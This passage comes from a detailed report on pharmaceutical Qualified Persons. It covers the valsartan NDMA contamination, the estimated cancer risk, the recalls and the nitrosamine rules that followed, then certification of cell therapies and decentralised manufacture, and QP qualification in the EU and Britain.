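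Even Huahai's worst batch, at 240 ppm, was below the ordinary threshold, so a laboratory could have run the general test correctly and still passed the batch.

The test for solvent residues produces a chromatogram, a graph on which each substance shows up as a peak at its own time. The FDA found at least one unidentified peak in the area where NDMA would be expected on the chromatograms of batches that Huahai had made in 2012 to validate the new process. Huahai told the inspectors that it had known of such a peak and taken it for noise.

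### How much NDMA, and how much cancer

The EMA's committee collected Huahai's own measurements and those of the companies that made tablets from its valsartan:

| Material | NDMA | NDMA in a daily dose of 320 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Huahai's active substance, mean | 60.13 ppm | 19.2 µg |
| Huahai's active substance, highest batch | 240.1 ppm | 76.8 µg |
| Tablets, highest mean reported by one company | 75.4 ppm | 24.1 µg |
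| Acceptable intake under the later rules | 0.3 ppm | 0.096 µg |

The committee estimated ordinary exposure through food, drink, air and water at 0.1 to 1 µg a day. The tablets in the third row therefore added roughly 24 to 240 times that amount.

In August 2018 the EMA estimated that there could be one extra case of cancer for every 5,000 patients who took the highest dose, 320 mg, every day for seven years (*Update on review of recalled valsartan medicines*, 2018). Pharmacy Magazine's *EMA* reported that the agency based the estimate on the average of 60 ppm and compared it with a lifetime cancer risk of one in three.

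The result can be reproduced by assuming that risk rises in proportion to the total amount swallowed. The acceptable intake corresponds to one extra cancer in 100,000 people over a lifetime. A 320 mg dose at 60 ppm contains 200 times that intake, which would mean 200 extra cancers in 100,000 people over 70 years. Over seven years, a tenth of that time, the risk would be 20 in 100,000, or one in 5,000. On the same assumptions, a patient who took 80 mg a day for two years had an extra risk of about one in 70,000.

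In September the agency estimated a risk of the same order of magnitude for July 2012 to July 2018. A later worst-case calculation was based on exposure to the highest levels of NDEA for four years and of NDMA for six. It gave 29.5 extra cancers per 100,000 patients, or about one in 3,400 (Spinei, 2019, *Background on cases of sartans with N-nitrosamine impurities*).

These figures come from animal experiments, chiefly in rats. The evidence from people is weak because the available studies estimated NDMA intake from food questionnaires and did not measure other carcinogens in the same meals. People also differ in how they break down NDMA and repair the damage it does to DNA. The estimates are useful for judging the scale of the harm, but nobody could use them to tell whether a particular patient's cancer came from the tablets.

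### The recalls

It is hard to count all the recalled medicines. Regulators had no central database linking the makers of active substances to finished medicines across the different types of authorisation, a shortcoming O'Donnell listed in a presentation on how they managed the incident. Thirty-four companies with authorisations for valsartan medicines answered the EMA committee's questions, though not all of them had bought from Huahai. The EU, the United States, China, Taiwan and South Korea all stopped supplies. GaBI Online's *FDA closes Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical warning letter* (2021) reported that the recalls later extended to losartan and irbesartan from at least ten companies.

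According to Wierer, European state laboratories tested 2,000 samples of finished sartan medicines for NDMA and found too much in 253. All 253 were valsartan, and 240 of them involved a single manufacturer, which he did not name. The samples included products that companies had already recalled, so the proportion cannot be applied to the market as a whole.

By the end of January 2019 the EDQM had suspended eleven certificates of suitability, seven for valsartan and two each for irbesartan and losartan. Each certificate confirms that the tests in the European Pharmacopoeia, the official book of quality standards, are suitable for a particular manufacturer's substance. The holders were in China, India and Mexico. The recalls caused critical shortages of sartans.

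### What a QP could have known

The best evidence was in Huahai's file on the process change. A QP at a tablet factory could learn of the change only if the quality agreement obliged Huahai to report it. Wierer reported that inspectors found these agreements did not allow the authorisation holders and medicine manufacturers to fully meet their responsibilities.

With a better agreement, the QP could have asked for Huahai's assessment of the change. The FDA found that Huahai had not considered whether toxic impurities might form from the breakdown products of its solvent. The QP or an adviser would have needed to know the chemistry of the process to notice this omission. That knowledge existed, since EFPIA, the association of research-based drug companies, told regulators that many applicants had identified and controlled the risk of nitrosamines in other products. Its reply is in the EMA's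 *Overview of comments received on recommendations in report on lessons learnt* (2020).

An auditor at the plant had other clues, including two intermediate batches that had failed a test because of an unknown impurity. Huahai had reprocessed them and released them for further production without identifying the impurity. Inspectors in 2018 also found poor cleaning, problematic recovery of solvents and inadequate follow-up of complaints. But auditors often see little of a plant. AESGP, which represents makers of non-prescription medicines, complained in the same consultation that suppliers limit access to documents, make several customers share one audit and sometimes refuse a visit. It said some also charge a fee, giving £5,000 as an example.

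Test results gave the QP the smallest chance of detecting the contamination. The QP would have received a certificate of analysis with every result within its limits, and repeating those tests in Europe would not have changed them. The complaint of June 2018 shows that someone who asked about an unidentified peak could discover the contamination, but six years passed before this happened.

Some of the relevant information was not available to any QP. A supplier with a certificate of suitability gives the confidential details of its process to the EDQM and need not share them with its customers. Manufacturers do not declare solvent recovery as part of their process, so the authorities generally do not assess it either. State laboratories published their methods for measuring NDMA in sartans only in September 2018. To test for NDMA in 2014, a QP would have had to know to look for it, develop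 a method and choose a limit.

A QP therefore had almost no chance of catching the fault while reviewing a batch. It could have been caught earlier, when the company approved the supplier and its new process, but that depended on the chemists and auditors whose work the QP relied on.

### Who answered for it

Huahai suffered the most direct consequences. The FDA stopped imports from the plant in September 2018 and sent its warning letter in November, addressed to an executive vice president and holding the company's management responsible for correcting the faults. In Europe, the EDQM suspended Huahai's certificates, and the Italian regulator issued a statement that the plant did not comply with GMP. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that the inspectors had found nine major deviations and that Huahai had not seen the need for new controls when it changed its process.

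Huahai argued that NDMA was difficult to detect, that other firms had also missed it, and that predicting it required more than the industry's usual practice. The FDA replied that common practice may fall short of GMP and that Huahai's valsartan contained far more NDMA than other firms'. Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination* noted that FDA leaders had earlier taken the opposite view on whether Huahai should have known. The FDA had closed the warning letter by November 2021.

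Authorisation holders had to recall their medicines and review their products. In June 2020, regulators published a study of the lessons with 40 recommendations. It called for holders to know manufacturing processes better and for more effective audits of active-substance makers (Bioprocess Online, 2020). AESGP objected that holders already knew their responsibility. It argued that a holder must be able to rely fully on a supplier whose confidential process the authorities have assessed.

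Regulators also accepted criticism of their own system. They had not previously recognised nitrosamines as potential impurities in sartans, according to the EMA's *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt from presence of nitrosamines*. Besides clarifying companies' duties, they recommended changes to their own guidance on impurities and to their cooperation with authorities abroad.

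Wierer's and Spinei's accounts of the inspections, the FDA's letter and the EMA's 2025 review mention no sanction against a QP, though a national authority or professional chamber may have disciplined someone without publishing the decision. The FDA's first charge concerned the plant's quality unit, the department that approves or rejects batches under US rules, rather than the QPs who had certified the tablets in Europe.

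### The rules on nitrosamines in 2026

The sartan review ended in April 2019 and gave manufacturers two years to change their processes. In September 2019 the EMA and the national regulators extended the work to all medicines with chemically made active substances, and in 2020 to biological medicines. Each authorisation holder had to assess its products for the risk of nitrosamines, test those at risk, and reduce any contamination the tests confirmed. The last deadline passed in October 2023, but holders must still revisit their assessments when new information appears, and companies applying for a new authorisation must submit an assessment with the application.

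Since November 2020, the nitrosamine limits for sartans have applied to the finished medicine rather than only to the active substance. The limits are meant to keep the extra cancer risk below one in 100,000 over a lifetime of treatment. When there is too little animal data on a nitrosamine, regulators use its chemical structure to assign it to one of five categories, with limits from 18 to 1,500 nanograms a day. The EMA had published more than 170 limits by July 2025.

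What happens to a contaminated product depends on the amount:

- Above the limit, regulators treat it as a quality defect and decide whether a recall is necessary. They may tolerate a higher level for up to three years while the company corrects the cause.
- Between a tenth of the limit and the limit, the holder must amend the marketing authorisation.
- At or below a tenth of the limit, the authorisation normally stays as it is.

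If a medicine's marketing authorisation includes a nitrosamine limit, the QP cannot certify a batch that exceeds it, because the batch fails its specification. If there is no limit, the QP relies on the authorisation holder's judgement that the risk is negligible. Since 2023, state laboratories have also regularly tested medicines that the EMA assessed for the whole Union and compared the results with the companies' data.

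Around 40% of medicines on the market may be at risk from nitrosamines that form from the active substance. Manufacturers cannot simply purify these nitrosamines away. Regulators and industry are still drafting an addendum on nitrosamines to ICH M7, the international guideline on impurities that damage DNA, with a target date of May 2028.

### Conformity and safety

The QP certifies only conformity. The authorisation holder and the regulators deal with safety when they agree on the process and the tests. Huahai's valsartan could meet every limit in the specification because the people who wrote it had not thought of NDMA. Conversely, a batch fails if its tablets contain slightly too little valsartan, although it might harm nobody.

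This division makes sense because a QP sees the records of a batch, but not the clinical data or the toxicology. If each QP could add or waive requirements, the same medicine would meet different standards in different factories.

The division is less clear for valsartan, because conformity includes GMP for the active substance, which requires a manufacturer to examine what a new process might produce. If Huahai should have foreseen the NDMA, as the FDA concluded, the certificates were wrong about GMP, even though the QPs had no reason to think so. EFPIA similarly told regulators that proper application of the principles of ICH M7 would have prevented the problem, but noted that the guideline did not yet exist when companies developed the sartans. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the NDMA, the certificates were correct even though patients took a carcinogen for six years.

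In 2019 regulators also began to investigate reports of NDMA in ranitidine, a heartburn medicine, and suspected that the drug itself breaks down into NDMA over time. If so, a box could meet the NDMA limit on the day the QP signed and exceed it months later in a patient's home. The EU suspended the authorisations of all ranitidine medicines in 2020.

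## Personalised and decentralised medicines: certification when every batch is different

Unlike the QPs who certified valsartan, a QP who certifies a medicine made from a patient's own cells often cannot rely on tests of a sample or wait until the laboratory has finished.

A patient whose lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells, has returned after chemotherapy may receive CAR-T therapy. A hospital filters T cells, a type of immune cell, out of the patient's blood and sends them to a factory. Staff there use a modified virus to insert a gene that lets the cells recognise the cancer, then multiply the cells and send them back in a bag for a single infusion. The batch is one dose because only that patient can use the cells.

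His treatment is an advanced therapy medicinal product, the EU's category for gene therapies, cell therapies and engineered tissues. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice specific to Advanced Therapy Medicinal Products* (2017) govern its certification instead of Annex 16, and other GMP guidelines apply only where these refer to them. A QP for these products also needs training in subjects such as cell biology and potency testing, which measures whether the cells work as intended. According to the trade publisher GMP Publishing, the revision that inspectors proposed in the EMA's *Concept paper on the revision of Part IV Guidelines* (2025) concerns only sterile manufacture, so it would not change the QP's role.

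### What a batch of one changes

Laboratory testing uses up cells that the patient could otherwise receive. Manufacturers normally keep enough of each batch to repeat all the tests twice, and a fully packed unit until at least a year after the expiry date. For a product made from the patient's own cells, the Commission does not expect manufacturers to keep a packed unit, because the patient should receive it. A photograph or copy of the label in the batch record is enough. The company need not keep reference samples of the original cells either. If the patient falls ill after the infusion, investigators may have little left to examine.

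It is also harder to show that the process works. A manufacturer usually validates a process with at least three consecutive batches, but patients' cells differ even before manufacturing starts. The Commission lets companies use cells from healthy donors instead, if they assess how representative these are. A company may also validate the process while it is already treating patients, but the QP must have the results and conclusions before certifying the batch. Neither method removes the variation between patients. For example, chemotherapy may have weakened a patient's cells, so a process that worked with donors' cells may fail with them.

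Before certification, someone must also verify that the cells came from the person who will receive them. A warehouse mix-up between two patients' cells can harm both of them, unlike a mix-up between two cartons from the same batch of tablets.

### Certification in two stages

Some cell therapies must reach the patient within hours or days, while a conventional sterility test takes 14 days because the laboratory has to wait for any microbes to grow. If freezing the cells does not harm them, the company can wait for the result. Otherwise the Commission allows certification in stages, for example:

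1. A designated person reviews the production records, the available test results and any results from monitoring the air and surfaces in the clean room.
2. The QP makes an initial certification, which allows the hospital to give the infusion.
3. The laboratory finishes the remaining tests.
4. The QP considers these results and makes the final certification.

With the first signature, the QP vouches for the work and the results so far, but not for the bag's sterility, which is still unknown. The company must therefore have a written procedure for late failures, including how to contact the clinical staff. If microbes appear in the culture on day nine, the doctors can examine the man and treat an infection, but no one can recall the cells. The final certification comes too late to keep a bad batch from this patient, but it can still protect later patients because the company must investigate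 every failed result and correct any fault it finds in the process.

### Release outside the specification

If the specification requires at least 80% of the cells to be alive and the laboratory finds 74% before the bag leaves the factory, the QP must not certify the batch. As with tablets, the exception for unexpected deviations covers only products that meet their finished product specification.

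A tablet factory would destroy the batch and make another. The man may not live long enough for a second attempt, and a new batch made from his cells might also fail. The Commission therefore allows the company, in exceptional cases, to supply a cell or tissue product that has missed its specification. The patient must need it to avoid an immediate and significant hazard, taking into account the other treatments available and what would happen without the cells.

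The request must come from the treating physician. In practice the physician can hardly ask before the company has reported the failure, so the request may well follow a call from the factory. The steps are then as follows:

- The manufacturer gives the physician its evaluation of the risks and states that it is supplying the product at the physician's request.
- The physician confirms acceptance, and the manufacturer records this.
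- For a marketed product, the marketing authorisation holder and the regulator that supervises the release site receive notice. In a clinical trial, the manufacturer immediately tells the sponsor (the organisation running the trial), which informs the regulator.

The QP has no stated role in these steps. The Commission's rule that a QP must certify every batch applies "without prejudice" to this exception, so the manufacturer may supply the bag without a certificate. This is sensible, because the QP would otherwise have to declare that a result of 74% met a limit of 80%. The Commission assigns the risk evaluation to the manufacturer but does not specify who writes it. The QP would be an obvious person to consult.

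The physician is therefore responsible for the decision to treat, and the manufacturer for an honest and complete evaluation, the work in the factory and the investigation of the failure. The legal basis for supplying the bag is less clear. In the same guidelines, the Commission insists that nothing in them departs from the terms of the marketing authorisation, which this bag does not meet. The closest basis is probably Article 5(1) of the 2001 directive, which lets Member States exempt medicines that a health professional orders for an individual patient under that professional's direct personal responsibility, but the section on these products does not cite it. National law determines how a court would divide damages between hospital and company.

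The doctor is better placed than the QP to weigh the risk, because the doctor knows the patient and what he stands to lose by waiting. QPs certify conformity because one decision usually covers thousands of unknown patients, but here there is only one, and he is known. The doctor's request may still add little protection, since a doctor with a dying patient may accept almost anything and have no good way to judge whether 74% is much worse than 80%. The manufacturer's evaluation is the weak point, because it is useful only if the company has data on earlier patients who received cells of similar quality.

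The Commission does not say how often "exceptionally" can be, and it gives no figures on how often companies supply such products. Regulators should be able to count these cases from the notices. A high count could mean that the process is unreliable, or that the specification is too strict for the cells of very sick people. The Commission accepts that some failures are due to the patient rather than the factory, but it wants the process reviewed if deviations recur.

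### Which work in a hospital needs a QP

Hospital staff often prepare the cells for infusion after the QP has certified them, by thawing, washing or diluting them or loading them into a syringe. The Commission calls this reconstitution, not manufacture, and allows it outside GMP conditions. The manufacturer must give detailed instructions and, for a marketed product, prove that they work, but it is not responsible for whether the hospital follows them. Growing cells, or mixing a patient's cells with a virus that carries a new gene, is manufacture and needs certification.

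Some hospitals also make cell therapies themselves under the hospital exemption. It covers products that a hospital prepares on a non-routine basis for an individual patient in the same Member State, under the exclusive professional responsibility of a medical practitioner. The 2001 directive does not apply to these products, so EU law requires no QP, although the quality standards must be equivalent to those for authorised products. Member States have applied the exemption very differently, and under the new directive they will have to collect data on it and review the data every year.

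### Decentralised manufacture in the EU

In decentralised manufacture, the last steps take place at many small sites close to patients. This suits products that spoil quickly or work better fresh. The 2001 directive complicates it by requiring a manufacturing authorisation even for partial manufacture. Every European site that makes advanced therapies must also have a QP, though sites may share one if that person can serve each of them continuously.

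The Commission's 2017 guidelines already provide for a central site in the EU that oversees the local sites. It ensures that the people involved in release are trained and audits how they work. A written contract allocates the duties. The QP at the central site is ultimately responsible for certification but may rely on information from qualified staff at the local sites, who must report any deviation to the central site immediately.

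The new directive, which mostly applies from December 2028, turns this arrangement into law and extends it beyond advanced therapies. The details and article numbers here come from the February 2026 compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Directive on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (2026). Under Article 142, decentralised sites do not need a manufacturing authorisation if they work under the responsibility of the central site's QP. The central site does need one, and under Article 143 its application must describe the work at the other sites and show that it has the procedures and resources to oversee them. For each site, the QP must confirm in writing that the applicant has verified GMP compliance by audit.

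Article 148 adds registration. Suppose a company in Belgium wants a hospital in Lyon to carry out the last step. The Belgian company asks the French regulator to register the hospital and submits:

- the hospital's address, a local contact and its written agreement to take part
- the products, the steps it will perform, and its premises and equipment
- the QP's written confirmation of the audits, with the latest audit report if the regulator asks for it
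- proof that the QP at the central site has the resources to supervise the hospital.

Work can start once regulators have approved decentralised manufacture for the product, the French regulator has registered the hospital, and the Belgian regulator has linked the hospital to the central site in the EU database. The French regulator can choose to inspect the hospital before registering it, and supervises the work in Lyon once it starts.

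### The British rules

Britain already has such a system. *The Human Medicines (Amendment) (Modular Manufacture and Point of Care) Regulations 2025* came into force on 23 July 2025, six months after ministers signed them. In September the British regulator, the MHRA (2025), still described itself as being at the start of implementation. Hospitals, ambulances and local care settings can now complete the final steps of manufacture, according to *UK Introduces World-First Framework for Point-of-Care Advanced Therapies Manufacturing* (2025), a news item from AABB, an association for transfusion and cell therapies.

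The regulations cover two kinds of product. A point-of-care product is one that can only be made at or near the place of use, for reasons such as a short shelf life. A modular product is one that the regulator considers necessary or expedient to make in a relocatable unit. The company must keep a master file for each product, describing the sites, the manufacturing and release processes, and how the company supervises them from a control site.

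The main difference from the EU is in how a company adds a hospital:

| | EU, February 2026 text | British point-of-care rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the manufacturing licence | The central site | The company that runs the control site |
| Adding a site | A national regulator must register it before work starts | The company approves it under its own procedure and includes the change in its yearly update to the regulator |
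| Main evidence about a site | QP's confirmation of an audit, and the registration form | Master file, which the regulator may ask to see at any time |
| Regulator's power over a single site | Can inspect it and refuse to register it | Can suspend work there, after which the company must apply to use it again |
| QP's task | Certify each batch | May instead secure that each product complies |

The British regulator might therefore learn of a new hospital almost a year after the hospital began work. But the regulator has already examined the company's procedure for approving sites, and the company must apply for a variation of its licence to change that procedure or its arrangements for supervision. The last row matters for medicines made one at a time, which may not have a batch number. The regulations allow another product identifier instead, and labels must normally carry the patient's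 name and a unique patient identifier.

### Can one QP answer for forty hospitals?

If a central site oversees 40 hospitals that each treat three patients a week, it has 120 batches to certify a week, or 24 every working day. A single QP working eight hours a day would have 20 minutes for each batch and no time for anything else. Auditing every hospital once a year would add nearly one audit a week. This QP could not be present where the work is done, and the Commission warns that manufacture at several sites increases the risk of variation.

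Defenders of the new rules can answer that the QP in Ireland did not have to be present at the Indian factory to certify the cetirizine tablets. Decentralised sites might even be easier to supervise, because they all carry out the same steps. An error at one site would often harm one patient rather than thousands. Each hospital's regulator also knows where the hospital is and can inspect it.

The comparison with cetirizine is only partly fair. The Irish QP had a confirmation from another QP in Portugal, where a laboratory had tested the tablets. A hospital in Lyon needs no QP of its own, and its patient may receive the product within the hour. The written confirmation is also weaker than it may seem, because the QP who attests that the company has verified the hospital through audits need not have carried out those audits. The company has an interest in the hospital passing, and an official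 inspector need not have visited beforehand.

An audit can establish that a hospital has suitable rooms, trained staff and sound procedures, but not how a technician filled a particular bag six months later. For that the QP depends on the hospital's records, which is why Article 147 requires the company to give the QP access to its premises, electronic systems and documents. If the last step takes place in a closed machine that records temperatures and timings, a QP in Belgium may know more about it than the Irish QP knew about the dryer in India. If a technician works by hand and writes the record afterwards, the QP has little to rely on beyond the technician's own account.

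The QP can thus rely on audit and registration, rather than presence, to judge whether a site is fit for the work, but certifying a batch also requires reliable data from the day it was made and enough time to read them. Regulators can use the proof of resources in the registration form to insist on this. A company that proposed one QP for the 120 batches a week should find it hard to provide that proof.

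## Qualification and registration: the EU minimum and the British system

A QP who certifies from documents must know enough to notice what is missing from them. Article 49 of the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) sets the education and experience that Member States must require. It does not require an examination by the regulator, an interview or any inquiry into whether the candidate can stand up to an employer. Britain, which kept the QP role after leaving the EU, holds an oral examination and asks a sponsor to report on the candidate's character.

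### The conditions in Article 49

A candidate needs a university qualification, or one that the Member State recognises as equivalent, from a course of at least four years of theoretical and practical study. The course must be in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. An engineering degree does not meet this condition, however long the candidate has worked in medicines manufacturing.

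Two exceptions allow a shorter course. A course of three and a half years is enough if the candidate then completes at least a year of training, including six months in a public pharmacy, and passes a university-level examination. A three-year course also counts if the country also has a four-year course and recognises the two qualifications as equivalent.

The course must cover at least twelve subjects:

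- experimental physics
- general and inorganic, organic, analytical and pharmaceutical chemistry (four subjects)
- medical biochemistry, physiology and microbiology
- pharmacology and toxicology
- pharmaceutical technology, which is the making of tablets, injections and other forms of medicine
- pharmacognosy, the study of active substances from plants and animals.

The candidate also needs at least two years' practical experience with one or more licensed manufacturers, in analysing medicines and their active substances and in the other testing and checking needed to ensure their quality. A course of at least five years can reduce this minimum to one year, and a course of at least six years to six months.

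### A biologist without pharmacognosy

Suppose a biologist has a four-year degree and took options in pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, but never studied pharmacognosy. She has worked for three years at a company that fills an antibody medicine into vials, first for a year in the testing laboratory and then for two years supervising the filling line.

A candidate whose degree is long enough and in an accepted science is not excluded for missing a required subject, because Article 49 provides for degrees that fall short. The competent authority must ensure that she provides evidence of adequate knowledge of the subject. The article does not define this evidence, so one authority might accept a certificate from a university module while another might require an examination.

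The biologist's experience is the bigger obstacle. A strict reading of Article 49 counts only her year in the laboratory, because supervising a filling line is not analysis or testing. Authorities differ on how strictly to read it. The trade news item *Authority uses Margin of Interpretation regarding Qualification as QP* reports that the Danish regulator accepts experience from production, quality assurance or quality control, while German law requires two years in qualitative and quantitative analysis. She could therefore apply in Denmark now, but in Germany she would first need another year in a laboratory.

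Pharmacognosy will hardly help a QP to certify an antibody grown in cell culture. But Article 49 does not limit a QP to the type of product she trained on, and the subject is easier to justify if she later moves to a company that makes a laxative from senna leaves.

### The new qualification annex

The new directive moves these conditions to an annex. The table compares them with the compromise text that the Council of the European Union circulated in February 2026.

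| | 2001 directive | February 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the course | At least four years, with exceptions | The same |
| Accepted sciences | Six | The same six, plus biomedical engineering and biotechnology, and chemical engineering |
| Subjects in the course | Twelve | Eleven, without pharmacognosy |
| Content of the experience | Analysing, testing and checking medicines | Work that gives sufficient knowledge of manufacture, testing, supply chains, GMP, quality systems, regulatory processes and the documents behind a marketing authorisation |
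| Length of the experience | At least two years | At least two years full-time, or the equivalent part-time |
| Where the candidate gains it | Licensed companies | Licensed companies or non-commercial bodies |
| Reduction for longer courses | One year after a five-year course, 18 months after a six-year course | The authority may take off one year after a course of at least five years |

The February text is a working document that mixes inserted and deleted passages. Later points in the annex repeat the old conditions, including pharmacognosy and experience in testing. These points contradict the new conditions, so the negotiators presumably deleted them. The European Commission's health department, DG SANTE, announced in *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026) that the content of the package was final, although details could still change in the linguistic check.

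The trade news item *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* concludes that the new conditions "do not bring a real relief", but gives no reasons. In *GMP Update* in 2023, the same news service had called the Commission's proposed changes to the conditions important.

The biologist no longer needs pharmacognosy, and her two years on the filling line now count towards her experience. She must still show that she knows something about supply chains and regulatory documents, but she could learn this at her present company. Biotechnologists and chemical engineers also gain, since they can now enter with their own degrees. They still have to cover pharmacology, toxicology and the other nine subjects, or show that they already know them.

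Other candidates are worse off. Someone who has spent two years doing only laboratory analysis meets the present condition but may lack the broader knowledge that the new one requires. A graduate of a six-year course will need a year's experience instead of six months.

The news item is therefore roughly right about countries like Denmark, where the regulator already accepts experience outside the laboratory. The change should be considerable in Germany. But "sufficient knowledge" is a vaguer condition than two years of testing, so national authorities may still reach different decisions about the same candidate. Until the new directive applies, the biologist still needs evidence of pharmacognosy.

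### How Britain assesses candidates

In Britain, three professional bodies assess candidates on behalf of the MHRA and the Veterinary Medicines Directorate, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *The RSC Register of Eligible Qualified Persons* (2022). They are the Royal Pharmaceutical Society, the Royal Society of Biology and the Royal Society of Chemistry.

British law lists the same six sciences and twelve subjects as Article 49 but requires only a three-year degree. However, according to the Royal Society of Biology's *Guidance Notes for Applicants and Sponsors* (2025), no single first degree awarded in the United Kingdom fully meets the conditions of the study guide, which sets out what a QP must know. Candidates can fill the gaps with additional courses. If their education still falls short, the assessors do not invite them to an interview and may still charge the full fee.

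The biologist would go through these steps:

1. She joins the Royal Society of Biology, which requires chartered status or a membership based on at least three years of full-time study, or the equivalent (*Eligibility for Qualified Persons Application FAQs*).
2. She submits a registration form, from which the society checks her qualifications, membership and sponsor.
3. She and her sponsor complete the application form and the sponsor's report.
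4. A panel reviews the papers and questions her.
5. If she passes, her society certifies that she is eligible for nomination as a QP.
6. A company nominates her, and the regulator decides whether to accept her on its licence.

Applicants who are not pharmacists must show at least two years' experience of the kind described in Article 49, while pharmacists need only one. The experience can be gained in the UK or an EU Member State. The assessors want hands-on work that resembles what a certifying QP does. Auditing, project management and work on computer systems may supplement it but cannot replace it, and visits to other factories do not count. On the application form, applicants describe each job and state whether they were the person named on the licence for an activity, worked under that person's direct supervision, or collaborated directly with that person.

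The three bodies first published the study guide in 1978, and the present version has applied since September 2021. Its three foundation subjects are pharmaceutical law, the QP's professional duties and quality systems. Eight more subjects include statistics, microbiology, packaging and medicines for clinical trials. Unlike the university subjects, the guide also covers the decisions a QP has to make, such as whether a deviation prevents certification. Candidates must also know how Brexit changed the law. Those who may work in Northern Ireland need to know EU law as well as British law, because EU requirements for medicines remain relevant there.

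### The sponsor and the interview

The sponsor must belong to one of the three bodies and should be a practising QP who has known the candidate throughout the qualifying experience. A line manager in quality assurance may act as sponsor instead if the QP responsible for the candidate's work countersigns the report. Relatives of the candidate may not act as sponsors. The sponsor meets the candidate regularly, sometimes over several years, and arranges experience that the candidate's job does not provide.

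Before agreeing to support a candidate, the sponsor should judge whether the candidate can make difficult decisions and withstand the pressures of the job. The sponsor's report then has to assess, with examples, the candidate's assertiveness, integrity, behaviour under pressure and weaknesses. This is valuable because a university transcript doesn't show whether someone would refuse to certify a batch when under pressure to ship it.

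However, sponsors are not neutral, since they often work for the same company as the candidate and that company may need another QP. The guidance gives sponsors duties to the candidate, the employer, the inspectors, the professional body and the public, and these can conflict. As safeguards, the professional bodies keep the sponsor's report confidential and treat an inaccurate or misleading one as professional misconduct.

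The panel usually includes assessors from all three bodies who know the QP's work well. According to the Royal Society of Biology's *Qualified Persons involved in the manufacture of pharmaceuticals Study Guide* (2025), the assessors must be satisfied that the candidate could act as a QP in any licensed company after a suitable induction. The biologist should therefore expect questions about tablets and creams as well as vials. She should also practise with scenarios, such as deciding whether to certify a batch after the factory shortened its mixing time to meet a shipping date.

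Unlike a form, an interview lets the panel ask why a candidate would reach a decision. But she answers in a setting where refusing to release a batch has no consequences for her. The sponsor has seen her at work, so the sponsor's evidence is closer to the conditions in which she would make these decisions.

An earlier edition of the Royal Society of Biology's guidance, *Qualified Person involved in the manufacture of pharmaceuticals*, gave candidates 28 days from the date of the result letter to appeal. Counting the names in the Royal Society of Chemistry's *Qualified Persons register* (2024) would underestimate how many people pass, because chemists choose whether to appear in it and the society describes it as incomplete.

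### The licence and the code of practice

Passing the assessment makes the biologist eligible to be a QP, but does not make them the QP for any particular company. The regulator has agreed in principle that a person certified by the professional bodies can move from one licence to another, but it makes the final decision each time. It can also appoint a QP whom the bodies have not certified.

The MHRA, the veterinary regulator and the three professional bodies wrote a Code of Practice for QPs, which applies to all QPs in Britain, whether or not they belong to one of the bodies. Article 52 allows this kind of professional code. The three bodies can discipline their own members. A QP whom the regulator appointed directly might not be a member, in which case the main sanction short of prosecution is the regulator's control over who is named on the licence.

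Germany has a wider gap. The *EQPA Code of Practice for QPs* (2024), from the ECA Foundation, an industry body with an interest group for QPs, notes that professional rules cover licensed pharmacists, doctors and veterinary surgeons who act as QPs. No such code covers chemists and biologists. A pharmacist and a chemist working as QPs in the same German factory may therefore certify the same product under different disciplinary systems.

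### Status in Germany and Italy

The ECA Foundation compiled its national entries from feedback by QPs and inspectors, and most date from February 2023. They are therefore a better guide to practice than to the exact law. They describe two ways of granting QP status.

In Germany, a company nominates the QP and the local inspectorate approves the nomination. The person keeps QP status only while at least one licensed company nominates him or her, and someone who loses the status can regain it through a new nomination. Sweden and Portugal have similar rules.

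In Italy, the authorities assess candidates' education and experience and enter those who qualify in a national register. The certificate does not expire. Registration does not depend on an employer, so a QP who loses a job after a dispute with the company remains registered. The British system is in between, because eligibility comes from a professional body and outlasts any one job, but only the regulator can name a QP on a licence.

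The difference matters most to a QP who refuses to sign. In Germany, dismissal can end both salary and status, and the QP must then persuade a new employer to make the nomination. An Italian QP does not risk losing status this way, though the ECA Foundation's entries contain no evidence on whether Italian QPs refuse more often.

Germany also requires more than Article 49 does for some products. For medicines made from blood plasma, a QP needs three years' experience at a plasma manufacturer and six months in transfusion medicine or a related field such as medical microbiology. For radioactive medicines, a QP needs three years in nuclear medicine or radiopharmaceutical chemistry. These extra conditions make sense for products with special risks. Article 49 still requires "at least" a certain length of study and experience, although in 2004 EU legislators deleted the word "minimum" from its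 phrase "minimum conditions of qualification", which might suggest that states should not add conditions of their own.

### Moving to another country

Member States must accept one another's batch controls, but Article 49 does not oblige them to accept one another's QPs.

The Malta Medicines Authority's *Qualified Persons* explains that the authority issuing a manufacturing licence must approve any QP named on it. A QP accepted in Italy therefore needs a new approval to work under a Maltese licence. Belgium's regulator, the AFMPS, asks for a copy of the candidate's degree and an original certificate of the practical training. The Flemish or French-speaking authorities must first approve any foreign degree.

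The European Union's *Directive 2005/36/EC* (2005), the general law on professional qualifications, requires a state that regulates a profession to take account of qualifications from another Member State and assess whether they correspond to its own. Since every Member State applies Article 49 of Directive 2001/83/EC, an Italian QP's degree should usually be accepted in other Member States. Practical experience is more likely to cause difficulty. If a biologist qualified in Denmark based on her work on a filling line, for example, a German inspectorate could object that she had only one year in a laboratory.

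Some older QPs have a clearer right to move between member states, because the transitional rule in Article 50 lets them continue their work "within the Community". Article 50 gives no such express right to people who meet the conditions of Article 49.

British qualifications have been in a weaker position in the EU since Brexit. Under the consolidated 2005 directive (European Union, 2021), each Member State may let EU nationals practise with qualifications from outside the Union, but it does not have to. A British three-year degree might also be too short. Britain still accepts experience gained in the EU.

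An American company cannot simply hire someone in the United States as its QP. According to the trade news item *How to become a QP in the EU*, the position is tied to a European manufacturing authorisation, and a national authority must register the person.

### Contract QPs and continuing training

The conditions for becoming a QP also determine how many candidates a company can choose from. The news item on Denmark welcomed the regulator's approach because it opened the career to many people who could be good QPs. The new annex should have a similar effect elsewhere.

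Small companies often have too few batches to keep a QP busy. They may share a contractor with other firms, as long as the contractor is continuously available. Under the British study guide, candidates should know the requirements for QPs who work as independent contractors. Chemistry World's *What it takes to assume this essential role* profiles the consultant Nina Dosanjh, who worked as a development chemist and in quality control before she qualified.

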